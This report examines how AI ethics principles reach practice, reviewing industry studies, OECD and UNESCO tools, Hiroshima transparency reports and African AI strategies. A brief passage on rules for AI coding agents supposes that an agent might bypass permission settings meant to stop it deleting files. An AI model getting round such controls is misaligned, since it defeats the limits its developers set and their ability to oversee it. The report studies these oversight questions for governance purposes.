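A developer who is persuaded by a code of ethics still needs a way to act on it. *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) searched 100 documents and websites for ways to do so and found 121 "implementations" of AI principles from 14 countries. This broad category included 28 pieces of software, 26 guidelines, 20 laws, 16 assessment tools, ten training courses, eight standards, seven governance documents and six checklists.

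Most of the software dealt with fairness, discrimination and bias. A few tools addressed explainability, security and privacy. Tidjon and Khomh found none for accountability, responsibility, traceability, controllability or contestability (people's ability to challenge a decision), and they considered transparency only partly covered. Standards tended to set out governance policies and included few step-by-step technical instructions. Courses taught what AI ethics is more often than how to apply it.

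The pattern is understandable. A program can calculate a fairness measure from a model's predictions and a list of each person's group, but it cannot calculate accountability, which depends on who has authority to make a decision, who must answer a complaint and by when. Tidjon and Khomh attribute the gap partly to a lack of metrics. They also cite the dominance of people with technical backgrounds in the work and research funding from companies with their own priorities.

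Their finding of "no tools" is too absolute, even for 2022. Their list includes Data Version Control, which tracks versions of datasets and models, and IBM's AI FactSheets 360, which collects information about how a team built and deployed a model. Both support traceability, though neither fully provides it. The list is now too old to use as a catalogue, but it is still useful for showing that tools appeared first for the principles that were easiest to measure, and only later for accountability and traceability, which matter most to a student disputing a mark.

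### Obstacles inside organisations

Interviews and surveys help explain why organisations that have principles, and sometimes tools, still fail to apply them. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025, and finds progress. In the early studies, many developers had never considered fairness relevant to their work, and those who tested for it often did so on their own initiative or after a public scandal. Since 2023, researchers have found more companies with dedicated staff, regular fairness tests and internal audits. Some companies count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets.

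Some of the stronger evidence comes from a researcher who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners described a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. The review does not attribute this shift to international principles. Practitioners more often mentioned company policies and the EU's data protection law, although Australian practitioners also cited their government's voluntary AI principles.

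The obstacles have persisted. More than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies give this work a lower priority than building and releasing AI products. The people responsible for it usually have to fit into a product team's timetable and budget, so a bias test that needs a month may get a few days and examine only the obvious cases. Start-ups find it even harder to spare the time. When nobody is clearly responsible for documentation, it falls out of date as the model changes, and the person who notices a fault may have no authority to delay a release.

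A similar number of papers find that practitioners lack the knowledge they need. In one study, developers ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what each meant, then justified the model with the ones they had picked. Since fairness measures can conflict, almost any model will look fair on some of them. More than 100 papers also report that guidance is too abstract for the stage of work or the type of product, which supports the critics of general principles. But the complaint also applies to companies' internal policies, so it is not limited to texts that states negotiate.

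Bought-in models add a difficulty that no single organisation can solve. Suppose a school wants to know whether an AI tutor explains mathematics less well to pupils who write in a second language. The school knows which pupils those are but cannot see how the tutor works. The company that sells the tutor wrote its instructions but rents the underlying model from another company. The model's developer knows how it trained the model but has never seen the pupils' work. Deng and colleagues describe this fragmentation using the term "accountability horizon", from a 2023 paper by Cobbe and colleagues. The horizon is the point in the supply chain beyond which an organisation can no longer see who decided what.

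Schools may also have no one who can judge a supplier's claims. *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations* (2025), an interview study of organisations that put a social mission before profit, found that they struggled to match private-sector salaries and often left non-specialists to evaluate AI tools. Promising pilots also stalled in review or procurement. A slow review can be justified, since it may be the only time anyone checks the product, but it offers little protection if the reviewers cannot assess what they are checking.

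Better paperwork will not remove all of these obstacles. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025; RAI stands for "responsible AI") began as an effort to help a technology organisation improve its templates, checklists and audit processes. While observing meetings and interviewing staff, the researchers concluded that the more pressing problem was that practitioners felt little connection to these tools and resisted using them. The study covered only one organisation, but its finding fits a wider concern in the review about "symbolic compliance", where a company adopts committees and forms that satisfy a regulator without changing its decisions.

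Most of this evidence is practitioners' accounts of their own work. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so the review can identify common obstacles but cannot show how much removing one would help. Its counts of papers show how often a problem comes up, not how serious it is. Only nine studies included participants from Asia, few dealt specifically with generative AI, and the reviewers excluded studies that looked only at public-sector developers. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, so they know the industry well but may have a stake in how it appears.

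### Three different gaps

There are at least three gaps between AI principles and practice, though writers on AI governance often describe them as one, and closing one does not close the others. Suppose a school uses AI to propose essay marks and takes the principle of human oversight to mean that a teacher should decide every mark.

If a school has no policy on who decides, one teacher may read every essay while another accepts whatever the software proposes, and neither breaks a rule. The company data mainly concern this lack of policy. Only 12.4% of companies report a policy on human oversight, but some of the others may have one that they have not published.

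A policy can exist without controls to enforce it. The school's handbook says that a teacher must approve every mark, but the software sends marks to pupils automatically at midnight. Deadlines, missing staff and unclear ownership all contribute to this gap. Of the 836 companies that report some impact assessment of AI, only 28.7% also report a policy on human oversight, so many may be identifying risks without having decided who should act on them. The experiment with the ACM code also tested a written policy without any controls attached.

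Having a control in place does not show that it works. For example, a school might change its software so that no mark goes out until a teacher presses "approve". If a teacher then approves 120 essays in four minutes, the control has operated as designed and the log shows 120 approvals, but it is hard to believe that anyone read the essays.

*Ethics by Configuration* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the third gap on a large scale. The study examined 40,079 files of instructions that developers had written for AI coding agents, which are systems that write and change software with limited supervision. Using language models to classify the text, it found rules corresponding to Australia's AI ethics principles in 39.4% of the files and 61.5% of the projects. Many of these rules were concrete. Accountability rules mostly required the agent to get a person's approval, and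 transparency rules required it to explain its work and report it honestly.

This is limited evidence that principles sometimes reach the people who build systems. Gao and colleagues counted any instruction whose content matched a principle, including some that developers may have written simply as good engineering practice. Most of the rules protected developers and project maintainers, and few concerned the wider public. Nobody has tested whether the agents follow the rules. The researchers suggest enforcing specific limits through permission settings. A setting that blocks an agent from deleting files is a stronger control than a written instruction not to delete them, but someone still has to test whether the agent can bypass it.

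The school could test its oversight in an afternoon. It could take 200 essays that teachers have already marked, give 20 plainly wrong proposed marks, and send all 200 through the normal approval process without releasing any results to pupils. If teachers correct 18 of the 20, the school has some evidence that its oversight works for obvious errors. If they correct three, it needs to change how teachers review marks, for example by having them mark each essay before they see the software's proposal.

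## The tools the OECD and UNESCO have added to their principles

The school in that example would have to design its own test, because none of the three frameworks contains one. The OECD and UNESCO have published several tools to help people apply their principles, but only some deal with the software a school uses.

| Tool | What it examines | Who does the work | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
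| Readiness Assessment Methodology (UNESCO) | A country | UNESCO and the government, often with consultants | A national report |
| OECD.AI Index | A country | OECD staff | Scores in five areas of policy |
| Ethical Impact Assessment (UNESCO) | One AI system | The public body that plans to buy or use it | A list of risks and ways to reduce them |
| Due diligence guidance (OECD) | A company's work with AI, including its suppliers and customers | The company | Policies, risk assessments, records and public reports |
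| Catalogue of tools and metrics (OECD) | Depends on the tool | Whoever picks a tool from it | Depends on the tool |
| Hiroshima reporting framework (run by the OECD for the G7) | An organisation's practices | The organisation itself | A published questionnaire |

### Tools that assess a country

The **Readiness Assessment Methodology** is a long questionnaire about a whole country. GCED Clearinghouse, an online library on global citizenship education, describes it and the Ethical Impact Assessment as the main tools for implementing the UNESCO Recommendation. UNESCO's *Readiness assessment methodology* turns the subjects of the Recommendation into questions in five areas: law and regulation, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and technology and infrastructure. The answers include both statistics and descriptions.

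Chile was the first country to complete UNESCO's AI readiness assessment. UNESCO hired a Chilean consulting firm, Foresight, which worked with a government ministry and finished in less than a year, according to indicelatam.cl, the website of a Latin American AI index. A consultancy also ran the assessment in Ukraine, according to PMCG's *AI Readiness Assessment in Ukraine*. In India, UNESCO worked with the electronics and IT ministry, with support from a private foundation, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit*.

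The assessment produces a report on the country's strengths and gaps. UNESCO's 57-page *Chile* (2023) opens with an overview of laws, institutions and culture. According to the OECD's *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026), an entry in a database of national policies, Cambodia's report found that the government was working on data protection and cybersecurity laws but had not finished a national AI strategy.

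UNESCO's best-known figure counts the countries taking part, whether or not they have completed an assessment. ITEdgeNews' *UNESCO to support more than 50 countries in designing ethical AI policy* (2023) gives 50 participants for that year. At least four countries have completed an assessment: Chile, El Salvador, India and Cambodia. The total is probably higher, since Uruguay, the Dominican Republic and Cuba were close to publishing theirs when indicelatam.cl described Chile's experience.

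The government decides what to do after the report. In May 2024, Chile updated its national AI policy and sent Congress a bill to regulate AI, and UNESCO linked both steps to its recommendations. The order of events fits that account, but Chile's policy dated from 2021 and many governments were drafting AI laws at the time, so Chile might have acted anyway. The evidence from El Salvador is vaguer. Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador* reports that the country "advanced its national AI agenda" after officials presented the assessment.

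The **OECD.AI Index** compares countries using statistics. The OECD (2026) published the Index's technical paper on 19 February 2026, after an expert group met eight times over two years. The Index has five components, one for each of the OECD's five recommendations to governments, from research investment to international co-operation. Each component is divided into sub-components with one or more indicators each, for a total of 28 indicators.

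To turn these indicators into scores, the OECD (2026) first makes data from different countries comparable and estimates missing values. It then converts the indicators to a common scale, because they use different units, such as dollars of research funding and numbers of graduates. Finally, it weights the indicators and combines them.

Combining scores can hide a weakness. Suppose an index rated five areas from 0 to 1 and took a simple average. A country with 0.9 in four areas and 0.2 in the fifth, its policy environment, would score 0.76, the same as a country with 0.76 in every area. A reader would need the component scores to tell the two countries apart.

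The OECD warns that the Index is not a ranking or an absolute measure of how far a country has implemented the Recommendation. It also advises caution when comparing years, because the indicators may change. The Index covers only OECD members, so it includes no African country, but the OECD hopes to add other countries that have joined the Recommendation.

None of the five components corresponds to the OECD's principles on transparency, robustness or accountability. The OECD's *AI Index*, an earlier project page, describes the original plan for a broader index, which would be based on all ten parts of the Recommendation, including the five values-based principles, and would inform the 2024 review. The narrower version is probably easier to calculate, because governments collect figures on research and skills but not on how many schools can explain a disputed mark.

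A high score therefore provides little information about any product. A school in a country that invests heavily in research and trains thousands of engineers could still release AI-generated marks that no teacher has read, while a school in a low-scoring country might check every mark. The Readiness Assessment Methodology has the same limit. A minister can learn from either tool that the country lacks a data protection law or enough trained staff, but a head teacher would learn nothing from them about the software on the school's computers.

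### Tools that can reach a system's design

UNESCO's **Ethical Impact Assessment** deals with a single AI system. UNESCO wrote it mainly for public bodies considering buying one, though developers can use it too. Officials first describe the system, its purpose and the people it will affect, and consider whether the task needs AI. They then answer questions based on UNESCO's principles, identify possible harms and decide how to reduce them. In its Recommendation, UNESCO also asks governments to involve people from different disciplines and groups, and to make assessments public where appropriate.

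Suppose a ministry is considering an AI tutor for 300 secondary schools. Its officials collect the supplier's documents and talk to teachers, parents and pupils. They find that the supplier deletes every conversation overnight, so nobody could investigate a complaint about a wrong answer. The ministry could reject the product, accept the risk and explain why, or require the supplier by contract to keep conversations for 60 days and then delete them. The contract clause would turn the assessment's finding into a requirement that someone can test.

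The ministry gains much less if it fills in the questionnaire after choosing the product, because by then officials may feel they can change only the wording of their answers. Officials also need enough technical knowledge to notice when a supplier's answer is incomplete. UNESCO can't require any ministry to use the tool or act on the result.

The OECD's main tool for companies is the *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which it approved in January 2026 (OECD, 2026) and published on 19 February, according to the law firm Freshfields. Due diligence here means continually finding, reducing and answering for the harm that a business may cause. The OECD says that all its members, 17 partner governments and the European Union back the guidance, but companies follow it voluntarily.

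The guidance covers suppliers of data, computing and money, companies that build or run AI systems, and companies that use AI in their ordinary business. It has six steps. A company that sells essay-marking software might follow them like this:

1. **Set policies and responsibilities.** The directors put a senior manager in charge and decide how much risk the company will tolerate.
2. **Identify and assess harms.** Staff find that the software gives pupils writing in a second language four marks fewer than teachers do for the same essays. They consider how serious this is, how many pupils it affects, how easily schools could correct the marks and how likely it is to happen again.
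3. **Stop or reduce the harm.** The company withdraws the feature while its engineers work on the fault.
4. **Track the results.** Staff repeat the test on new essays and record the essays, the measure and the outcome.
5. **Communicate.** The company tells schools what went wrong and what it has changed.
6. **Provide a remedy.** It pays for teachers to re-mark the affected essays.

The OECD lists practical examples under each step. Some are close to engineering work, such as keeping an up-to-date registry of AI systems, creating a way to switch off a system that misbehaves, and letting users appeal against a system's outputs. Few large companies report having a registry, so keeping one would be a change for most of them.

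The OECD's advice on traceability goes well beyond its 2019 principles. Companies could document the sources and processing of their data, the complete code, and the settings and computing resources needed to reproduce an output. They could also record how people use the outputs, what the company monitors, which results should trigger action, and the system's known limits and biases. An auditor could check a company's records against this list to find what was missing.

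The OECD's list mainly covers how a company builds and monitors a system, and does not include a record of each output. If a pupil disputed a mark, the company could hold every document on the list and still be unable to find out what the software did with that pupil's essay. The OECD also asks for these records only "where relevant and feasible", which gives a company room to leave out the most expensive ones.

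Companies have similar freedom elsewhere in the guidance. The OECD says its practical examples are not an exhaustive checklist, and that some will not suit every situation. The essay-marking company chooses its own limit on unfair differences in marks, and an outsider can check whether the software stays within it. But if the company sets the limit at five marks, the four-mark difference passes, and the guidance contains no figure that would show that this limit is too high.

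The OECD recognises that schools and small suppliers have little influence over a much larger company whose model they rent. It advises businesses to put their expectations into contracts, work with other customers to gain influence, and concentrate on "control points", the few companies on which many others depend. It also acknowledges that a business may be unable to stop using the developer of a general-purpose model because there are few alternatives. In that case, it advises the business to report the problem internally, keep monitoring the supplier and reconsider its decision when circumstances change. The advice is realistic, but it leaves a small company with little power to obtain a missing record.

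In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, OECD Watch, a civil society network that lobbied for stronger wording, welcomes the six-step approach but is disappointed that the final text does not identify AI's many risks to people and the environment. The OECD left out a fixed list so that the guidance would not become outdated, and it refers companies to other frameworks for particular risks. That may help a multinational with a legal department, but a five-person company selling software to schools would probably benefit more from a short list of the harms to look for first.

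Governments that have signed up to the OECD's wider rules for multinational companies maintain offices called National Contact Points, which handle complaints about companies. The AI guidance supports those rules, and the offices can use it when they consider a case. They can mediate and publish their conclusions but cannot fine a company, so they offer a weaker remedy than a court.

The **Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI** is an online collection of methods that other organisations have developed. One entry, from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, is a framework for consulting people outside a company while the company develops an AI system. The OECD's due diligence guidance refers readers to the catalogue for more specific help. The OECD has also planned a call for more open-source tools, whose code anyone can inspect and reuse.

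A good tool from the catalogue could come closer to a working system than any of the OECD's own texts. The essay-marking company, for example, might find a program that compares errors across groups of pupils and run it before every release. But a catalogue entry does not show that anyone uses the tool or that it suits a particular product. The company would still have to choose a tool, test it on real essays and decide which results should stop a release.

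### Reports that organisations write about themselves

The **Hiroshima reporting framework** collects organisations' own descriptions of how they manage AI risks. In 2023, during Japan's presidency, the G7 group of large advanced economies agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. It then asked the OECD to find a way to monitor whether organisations were adopting the code. The resulting framework, described in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, opened in February 2025.

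An organisation fills in a questionnaire on subjects such as risk, security, transparency, governance and the labelling of AI-generated content. The OECD publishes the full answers under the organisation's name. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes that being listed is not an endorsement or certification. According to the OECD's *Browse Reports*, taking part does not count as complying with any other framework.

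The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced the first reports, from 19 organisations. By 4 May 2026 the number had risen to 25, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by the research and advocacy group CAIDP. Though few, they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, which are among the most important developers. The OECD has since simplified the reporting form and opened it to organisations that use AI as well as developers. It planned to analyse the reports it received by 1 September 2026.

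Kerry, Kornbluh and colleagues (2026) consider the framework a significant advance in international AI governance. Its main strength is that it puts statements on the public record. If a company writes that outsiders test every major model before release, a journalist or former employee can challenge the statement if it is false.

Comparing the reports is harder. An OECD analysis of 20 reports found wide variation, partly because the form had so little structure (Hersey, 2025, *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*). It also found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks (EACCNY, *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*). Like the study of 2,972 companies, the analysis relies on what organisations choose to disclose.

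One of the early reports, Fayston Preparatory School's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (Timothy Kang, 2025), describes a framework for governing AI in education from kindergarten to the end of secondary school. It lists logs of misuse scenarios, oversight workflows, quarterly reviews and a yearly external audit. Staff would also record every step in handling an incident, from the first report to its resolution, in a secure register.

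Kang says repeatedly that none of this was in use. He adds that the framework had not collected any data and that he was looking for partners to try it out. Yet many of his answers begin with "Yes". When the form asks whether the organisation documents the steps it takes to deal with reported incidents, Kang answers that it does, then describes the procedure the framework would require. Anyone who counted the "yes" answers would credit the school with an incident register that nobody had used.

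The report is candid, and another school might find its designs useful. But the controls it describes are only plans, and there is no evidence yet that they work. The OECD could help readers distinguish plans from working controls by asking whether each control is planned, in use or tested, and when somebody last used it. This matters more now that the form is open to deployers, because many of them may be describing policies they have only just written.

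### How far the tools answer the critique

UNESCO's leaders accept that there is more to do. UNESCO and Saudi Arabia held the fourth Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Riyadh in September 2026, five years after states adopted the Recommendation. Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026) reports that UNESCO's deputy director-general, Åsa Regnér, said governance "struggles to keep pace" with AI. She said the forum would explore how to put ethical principles into practice.

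The forum seems to have made no decision that changes UNESCO's tools or creates new duties. Xinhua's *بدء أعمال منتدى اليونسكو العالمي لأخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي في الرياض* (2026) reports speeches and appeals for co-operation at the opening, and DevelopmentAid's *The 4th Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* describes the event as a place to exchange knowledge and experience. According to Xinhua, the head of the Saudi data and AI authority said that Saudi Arabia had launched a national framework for managing AI risks and a set of AI ethics labels that year.

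UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment can lead to a contract clause, and the OECD's due diligence guidance can lead to a test, a record or a remedy. So if Nyaaba and colleagues meant that the two organizations offer no way to get from principles to a working system, they were wrong. With both tools, the user still has to supply the number that makes a requirement testable, such as the 60 days or the one-mark limit.

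The imaginary university department from earlier shows how much these tools leave to the user. When its examinations officer checked 50 AI-proposed marks, one record lacked the model version. Only the officer's check could reveal that fault. A readiness assessment or a national index could not have found it, and the department could truthfully have written in a Hiroshima report that it logs every mark. An Ethical Impact Assessment might have led the department to require complete records from the start, and the OECD's guidance would have encouraged regular checks.

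The complaint about poor and multilingual countries is more justified. The OECD acknowledges that companies and governments in developing countries need technical help and guidance suited to local conditions, but it provides little of either. Its most practical suggestion is that small companies pool their resources. For example, several companies making speech software for Ghanaian schools could share the cost of a set of Dagbani recordings and test all their products on it. They would still have to agree on an acceptable error rate themselves, since neither the OECD nor UNESCO sets one.

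## From the African Union strategy to national action

Governments could also pool their resources. The African Union has promised its member states several common tools, such as standards for buying AI systems, which would save each government from writing its own. It planned to lay the groundwork in a first phase that ends in December 2026, but little of this work is visible so far.

### The timetable and the promised tools

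The African Union set aside 2024 for preparation and divided the rest of the work into two phases. Phase 1 (2025–2026) is for producing national strategies and governance frameworks, raising money and training staff. A review follows in 2027. Phase 2 (2028–2030) covers the core projects.

The African Union Commission, the organisation's permanent executive, is responsible for supporting member states as they write their national strategies and for writing a five-year implementation plan. The strategy's section on resources gives no total cost but lists member states and outside partners as the expected sources of funding.

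Six of the African Union's promises would bring its guiding principles closer to practice:

| Promise | What it would do | What the strategy leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Regional AI ethics board | Review applications from research groups that want to build large new AI systems with major effects on African societies | Whether a group needs the board's approval |
| Ethics guidelines adapted to Africa | Explain what ethical AI requires in African conditions | The content |
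| Public registers | List the AI systems in use in each country | Who keeps the register, and from when |
| Procurement standards | Set conditions for the AI that public bodies buy | The conditions |
| Readiness index | Track countries' progress on the priorities in their national strategies | The indicators |
| Monitoring portal | Show progress across the continent on a web dashboard | How to measure progress |

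Procurement standards would probably help schools most. A ministry buying an essay-marking system could copy a ready-made record-keeping clause into the contract, rather than learning that it needed one only after a student complained.

There is no clear sign that any of the six existed in early December 2026, although the African Union may have unpublicised drafts. Two newer bodies have similar names to the promised ethics board but do different work. One is a nine-member advisory group on AI, which grew out of a June 2024 request by the African Union's Peace and Security Council, according to TheCable's *Samson Itodo appointed to AU advisory group on AI*. The African Union's *AU Advisory Group on AI* describes a four-year mandate covering peacebuilding, democratic processes, misinformation and the military use of AI, with reports every six months. The other is Smart Africa's Africa AI Council,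 announced in allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025). Smart Africa is an alliance of governments and private partners that is separate from the African Union, although an African Union commissioner sits on its board.

Without an index, the African Union would struggle to refine its indicators in the 2027 review, as it plans to, because nobody would have used them yet. Reviewers would also find it hard to show whether anything had changed without figures from 2025 and 2026. In October 2026, African communication and technology ministers were already calling for faster implementation of the continent's digital commitments, as Romero Rams (2026) reported in *África demanda acelerar implementación de compromisos digitales*.

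### Counting the national strategies

National strategies are the easiest part of phase 1 to check. In July 2024, the African Union counted six members with a stand-alone AI strategy: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. A table in the OECD's *AI governance in Africa*, based on information from April 2026, has 18 entries for countries that have adopted one. Zimbabwe appears twice, under 2023 and 2026, and Lesotho appears both as an adopter and as still developing its policy. Counting Zimbabwe once and leaving out Lesotho gives 16 countries, fewer than a third of the African Union's 55 members.

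Even that number is uncertain. The OECD says Mauritania adopted its strategy in 2024, but *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (Onunwa and Shehu, 2025) found that the government had not formally adopted it by October 2025. It also reports that Cameroon launched a strategy in July 2025, which the OECD leaves out. Cameroon had not published the document, so outsiders could not check its contents.

The rise from six to 16 also overstates the progress since 2024, because the two organisations count differently. The OECD includes strategies from Tunisia and Ghana that it dates to 2022 and 2023. The African Union did not count either country among its six and said only that they had taken significant steps.

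Some governments will finish phase 1 without a strategy. Gabon was still finalising its strategy at the end of November 2026, according to *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030* (Whitehead, 2026). Most of the countries missing from the OECD's table have not got that far, and Onunwa and Shehu found no AI policy or roadmap in about 34 countries.

A government can adopt a national strategy without putting its principles into practice. Kenya's strategy is more concrete about infrastructure than about ethics. Williams (2026) reports in *Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda publish national AI plans* that the country plans to lay more than 100,000 kilometres of optical fibre by 2027, a target that could be checked against network records. On ethics, Onunwa and Shehu found that the strategy relied on principles of inclusion and fairness, without binding rules or clear arrangements for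 reporting.

In November 2026, Zimbabwe's cabinet added to the country's existing principles by approving a charter of ethical principles to accompany its 2026–2030 strategy, according to *Zimbabwe's Cabinet Approves National AI Charter* (Whitehead, 2026). The charter may help if ministries use it to write rules for particular systems. But in mid-2026 none of the new bodies proposed in the strategy was operating, so it was unclear who would write those rules.

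### What officials described in Nairobi

On 10 and 11 March 2026, senior officials and experts from 12 African countries met in Nairobi to discuss why AI policies were proving hard to carry out. The OECD organised the workshop with France's development agency and the British foreign ministry, and Kenya's technology ministry co-hosted it. The panels covered agriculture, language models and regulation. No panel focused on education, but many of the problems discussed would be familiar to people who work in schools.

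Money was one obstacle. Governments have competing demands on their budgets, foreign aid is falling, and the benefits of AI may take years to arrive. Participants also pointed out that a system needs monitoring, maintenance and retraining long after a pilot project ends. For example, a ministry might introduce an AI tutor with a two-year grant, and when the grant ends, the tutor could keep running with no money to pay the people who check its answers.

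Skills and data are also scarce. Trained specialists often leave for better jobs abroad, and regulators have few staff who can assess the risks of an AI system. Public data is often incomplete or in incompatible formats.

The OECD also reports a lack of clear mandates. Responsibility for AI is spread across ministries and regulators, and co-ordination between them is at an early stage. If an AI tutor exposed pupils' conversations, the education ministry, the telecoms regulator and the data protection authority might each expect another to act.

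The OECD summarises the discussion without saying how many countries reported each problem or how serious it was. Officials speaking to two possible funders also had a reason to emphasise their need for money. Still, the African Union similarly admitted in its strategy that it needed to build its own staff's skills before it could monitor the strategy effectively.

Countries can share some of the work. Since 2018, Masakhane, a community of African researchers and linguists, has developed open benchmarks covering more than 100 African languages. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems. If a benchmark covered the language a college needed, the college could use it to compare two products before buying either.

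### A scorecard for 24 countries

Onunwa and Shehu tried to measure how far governments had moved from strategy to implementation by October 2025. They work for Column, a commercial content and research studio, which published the review. It used 12 criteria in four groups:

- **Policy design:** a finished strategy, specific plans and a responsible institution
- **Implementation capacity:** a budget, public participation and active projects
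- **Governance and accountability:** laws, ethics and monitoring
- **External engagement:** regional co-operation, international co-operation and foreign investment in AI

The maximum score is 24, which implies two points for each criterion. Onunwa and Shehu do not explain what earns one point rather than two, and they publish only the totals. They say they reviewed 20 countries but give scores for 24. They also give Tanzania 10 points in one place and 13 in another.

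| Country | Score | Money for AI | Monitoring and law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 20 | No clear budget lines | Targets for one, three and five years, but no AI law |
| Ethiopia | 20 | About $7.7 million for its AI institute in the 2025 budget | No clear indicators and no AI law |
| Kenya | 19 | About $1.1 billion by 2030, mainly for infrastructure | No clear reporting system; AI bill still a draft |
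| Senegal | 18 | About $46 million for 2024–2028 | No detailed indicators and no AI law |
| Ghana | 17 | No financing framework | Indicators without a clear reporting structure; no AI law |
| Botswana | 3 | No dedicated budget | No monitoring system and no AI law |

A high score may not mean that a country governs AI well. Laws, ethics and monitoring account for only six of the 24 points, so a country with none of them could still score 18, the same as Senegal. Another six points depend on external engagement, for which Onunwa and Shehu often cite as evidence conferences a country has hosted or data centres that foreign companies plan to build.

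The descriptions of individual countries are more informative than the scores. In every region, Onunwa and Shehu found few dedicated budgets, little monitoring, and ethical commitments that governments seldom turn into enforceable rules. They found no country with a comprehensive, binding AI law. Mauritius had come closest, but its 2021 rules cover only financial advice given by robotic and AI systems.

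### South Africa's withdrawn policy

South Africa scored 19, although its policy was still a draft framework. The cabinet approved a full draft policy on 25 March 2026, and the government published it for comment on 10 April. The draft proposed seven new bodies, including a regulator to audit AI systems and an ombudsperson to hear complaints about AI decisions.

On 26 April, the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft after confirming that its reference list included fictitious sources, which an AI system had generated. The government suspended four officials and appointed two law firms to handle the disciplinary process and review policy documents. In December, Williams still described South Africa as being at the framework stage.

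The draft had gone through an official impact assessment, and senior civil servants across government had agreed to it before it reached the cabinet. None of these reviews stopped the false references, which a junior official could have found by looking up each source. Like the teacher's 120 hasty approvals, the civil servants' approvals were recorded but did not show that anyone had done the necessary check.

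This failure occurred because either nobody had the job of checking the references or the person who had it did not do it properly. Lack of money is a poor explanation, because checking a reference list takes a few days at most. Vague principles do not explain it either, since "every source must exist" is a clear requirement.

### Vague texts or scarce capacity

The African Union's wider record offers some support for the view that vague texts slow progress. *Strategic paradox* (Turobov, 2025) analyses 99 African Union policy documents and statements from 2017 to 2024 and finds that most are broad digital policies or communiqués. Turobov sees non-binding mandates, overlapping drafts and fragmented co-ordination in them. For instance, the African Union proposed a pan-African charter on ethical AI in 2018, and in 2026 the OECD still described an African charter on trustworthy AI as yet to be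 developed.

But there has also been little visible progress on the more specific promises, which vague wording does not explain. The African Union has already set out what a public register should contain, and a ministry could start one with a spreadsheet and a part-time official. Cost is also unlikely to be the main obstacle, since few large companies report having a registry of their AI models, although most could easily afford one.

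A more likely obstacle is that the African Union did not say who in each country should keep the register or when it should open, so an official who does nothing has missed no deadline and neglected no assigned duty. This vagueness concerns responsibility rather than the meaning of words such as "transparency". A government could fix it with a short instruction naming an office and a date.

Scarce capacity explains other delays better than wording does. Roughly 590 million Africans lack electricity, and regulators cannot inspect complex software without people who understand it. Onunwa and Shehu consider funding the biggest difference between successful and stalled strategies. Their scores are weak evidence for this, because a country earns points for having a budget. Their country descriptions also show that money does not guarantee accountability. Kenya has one of the continent's largest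 AI budgets but no clear reporting system, while Egypt has a monitoring system but no clear budget lines.

Turobov offers another explanation for the gap between promises and results. He argues that the African Union treats a lack of infrastructure as a reason to set ambitious policies, hoping they will attract money and lead to new institutions. If he is right, some of its promises were partly appeals for support from the beginning. This can work, since donors are more likely to fund a published plan than an unwritten one, but it also makes it harder for schools and companies to tell which promises they can rely on.

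Vague texts and scarce capacity also make each other worse. In a hypothetical example, ten education ministries that each spent six months writing their own conditions for buying AI would do 60 months of work in total. If the African Union instead spent 12 months on a model text and each ministry spent one month adapting it, the total would be 22 months. Common procurement standards would therefore matter most to ministries with few lawyers and engineers. No available study compares countries that have similar resources but differ in how specific their rules are, so it is not known how much of the delay each cause accounts for.

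### Using the laws that already exist

Governments can act without waiting for new AI laws or the African Union's tools. The African Union calls enacting and fully implementing existing laws a "crucial first step", and lists laws on data protection, consumer protection, access to information and cybersecurity among them. It then expects governments to look for gaps, such as the lack of standards for buying AI.

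Other sources take a similar view. In *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, Akana and King'ori expect data protection laws to play a key role in regulating AI in Africa. Spiniello (2026) argues in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?* that the strategy should be read together with the African Union's data protection convention and data policy framework. The OECD concludes from the Nairobi workshop that, where regulators have little capacity, better enforcement of existing laws may achieve more than new institutions.

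These laws could already help a student teacher who thinks an AI system has marked her essay unfairly. Data protection laws commonly let people see the personal data an organisation holds about them, so she could ask for the mark and any comments stored with it. The college's examination rules may allow her to appeal. If the supplier advertised tests of the system but never carried them out, the college might have a claim against it under consumer or contract law.

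A right to see a record is of little use if a college never made one, and a general data protection law is unlikely to require the college to store the version of the model that proposed a mark. Sector-specific rules can fill some of these gaps. Mauritius has issued guidelines on AI in higher education, and Tanzania has national guidelines for AI in schools and colleges.

Existing laws also need someone to enforce them. Kiemde and Kora cite a 2019 study that put the number of African countries with data protection laws at 17. Onunwa and Shehu count 35, and other counts reach about 45. By 2026, about 39 countries had a working data protection authority. The Republic of Congo has had a law since 2019 but, according to Onunwa and Shehu, no working authority to apply it. Danish Rayola, a lawyer they consulted, says that many regulators "lack the authority or resources to audit algorithms".

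Even so, adding a few AI specialists to a working authority is probably quicker than building a new one. Kenya's proposed AI bill would create an AI commissioner, who would need staff, a budget and procedures before inspecting any systems. Schools and examination boards may start using AI long before then. In 2025, the Democratic Republic of Congo was exploring AI for marking exams while its national AI strategy was still a draft. Its education authorities could ask examiners to re-mark a sample of the papers by hand without waiting for the strategy.

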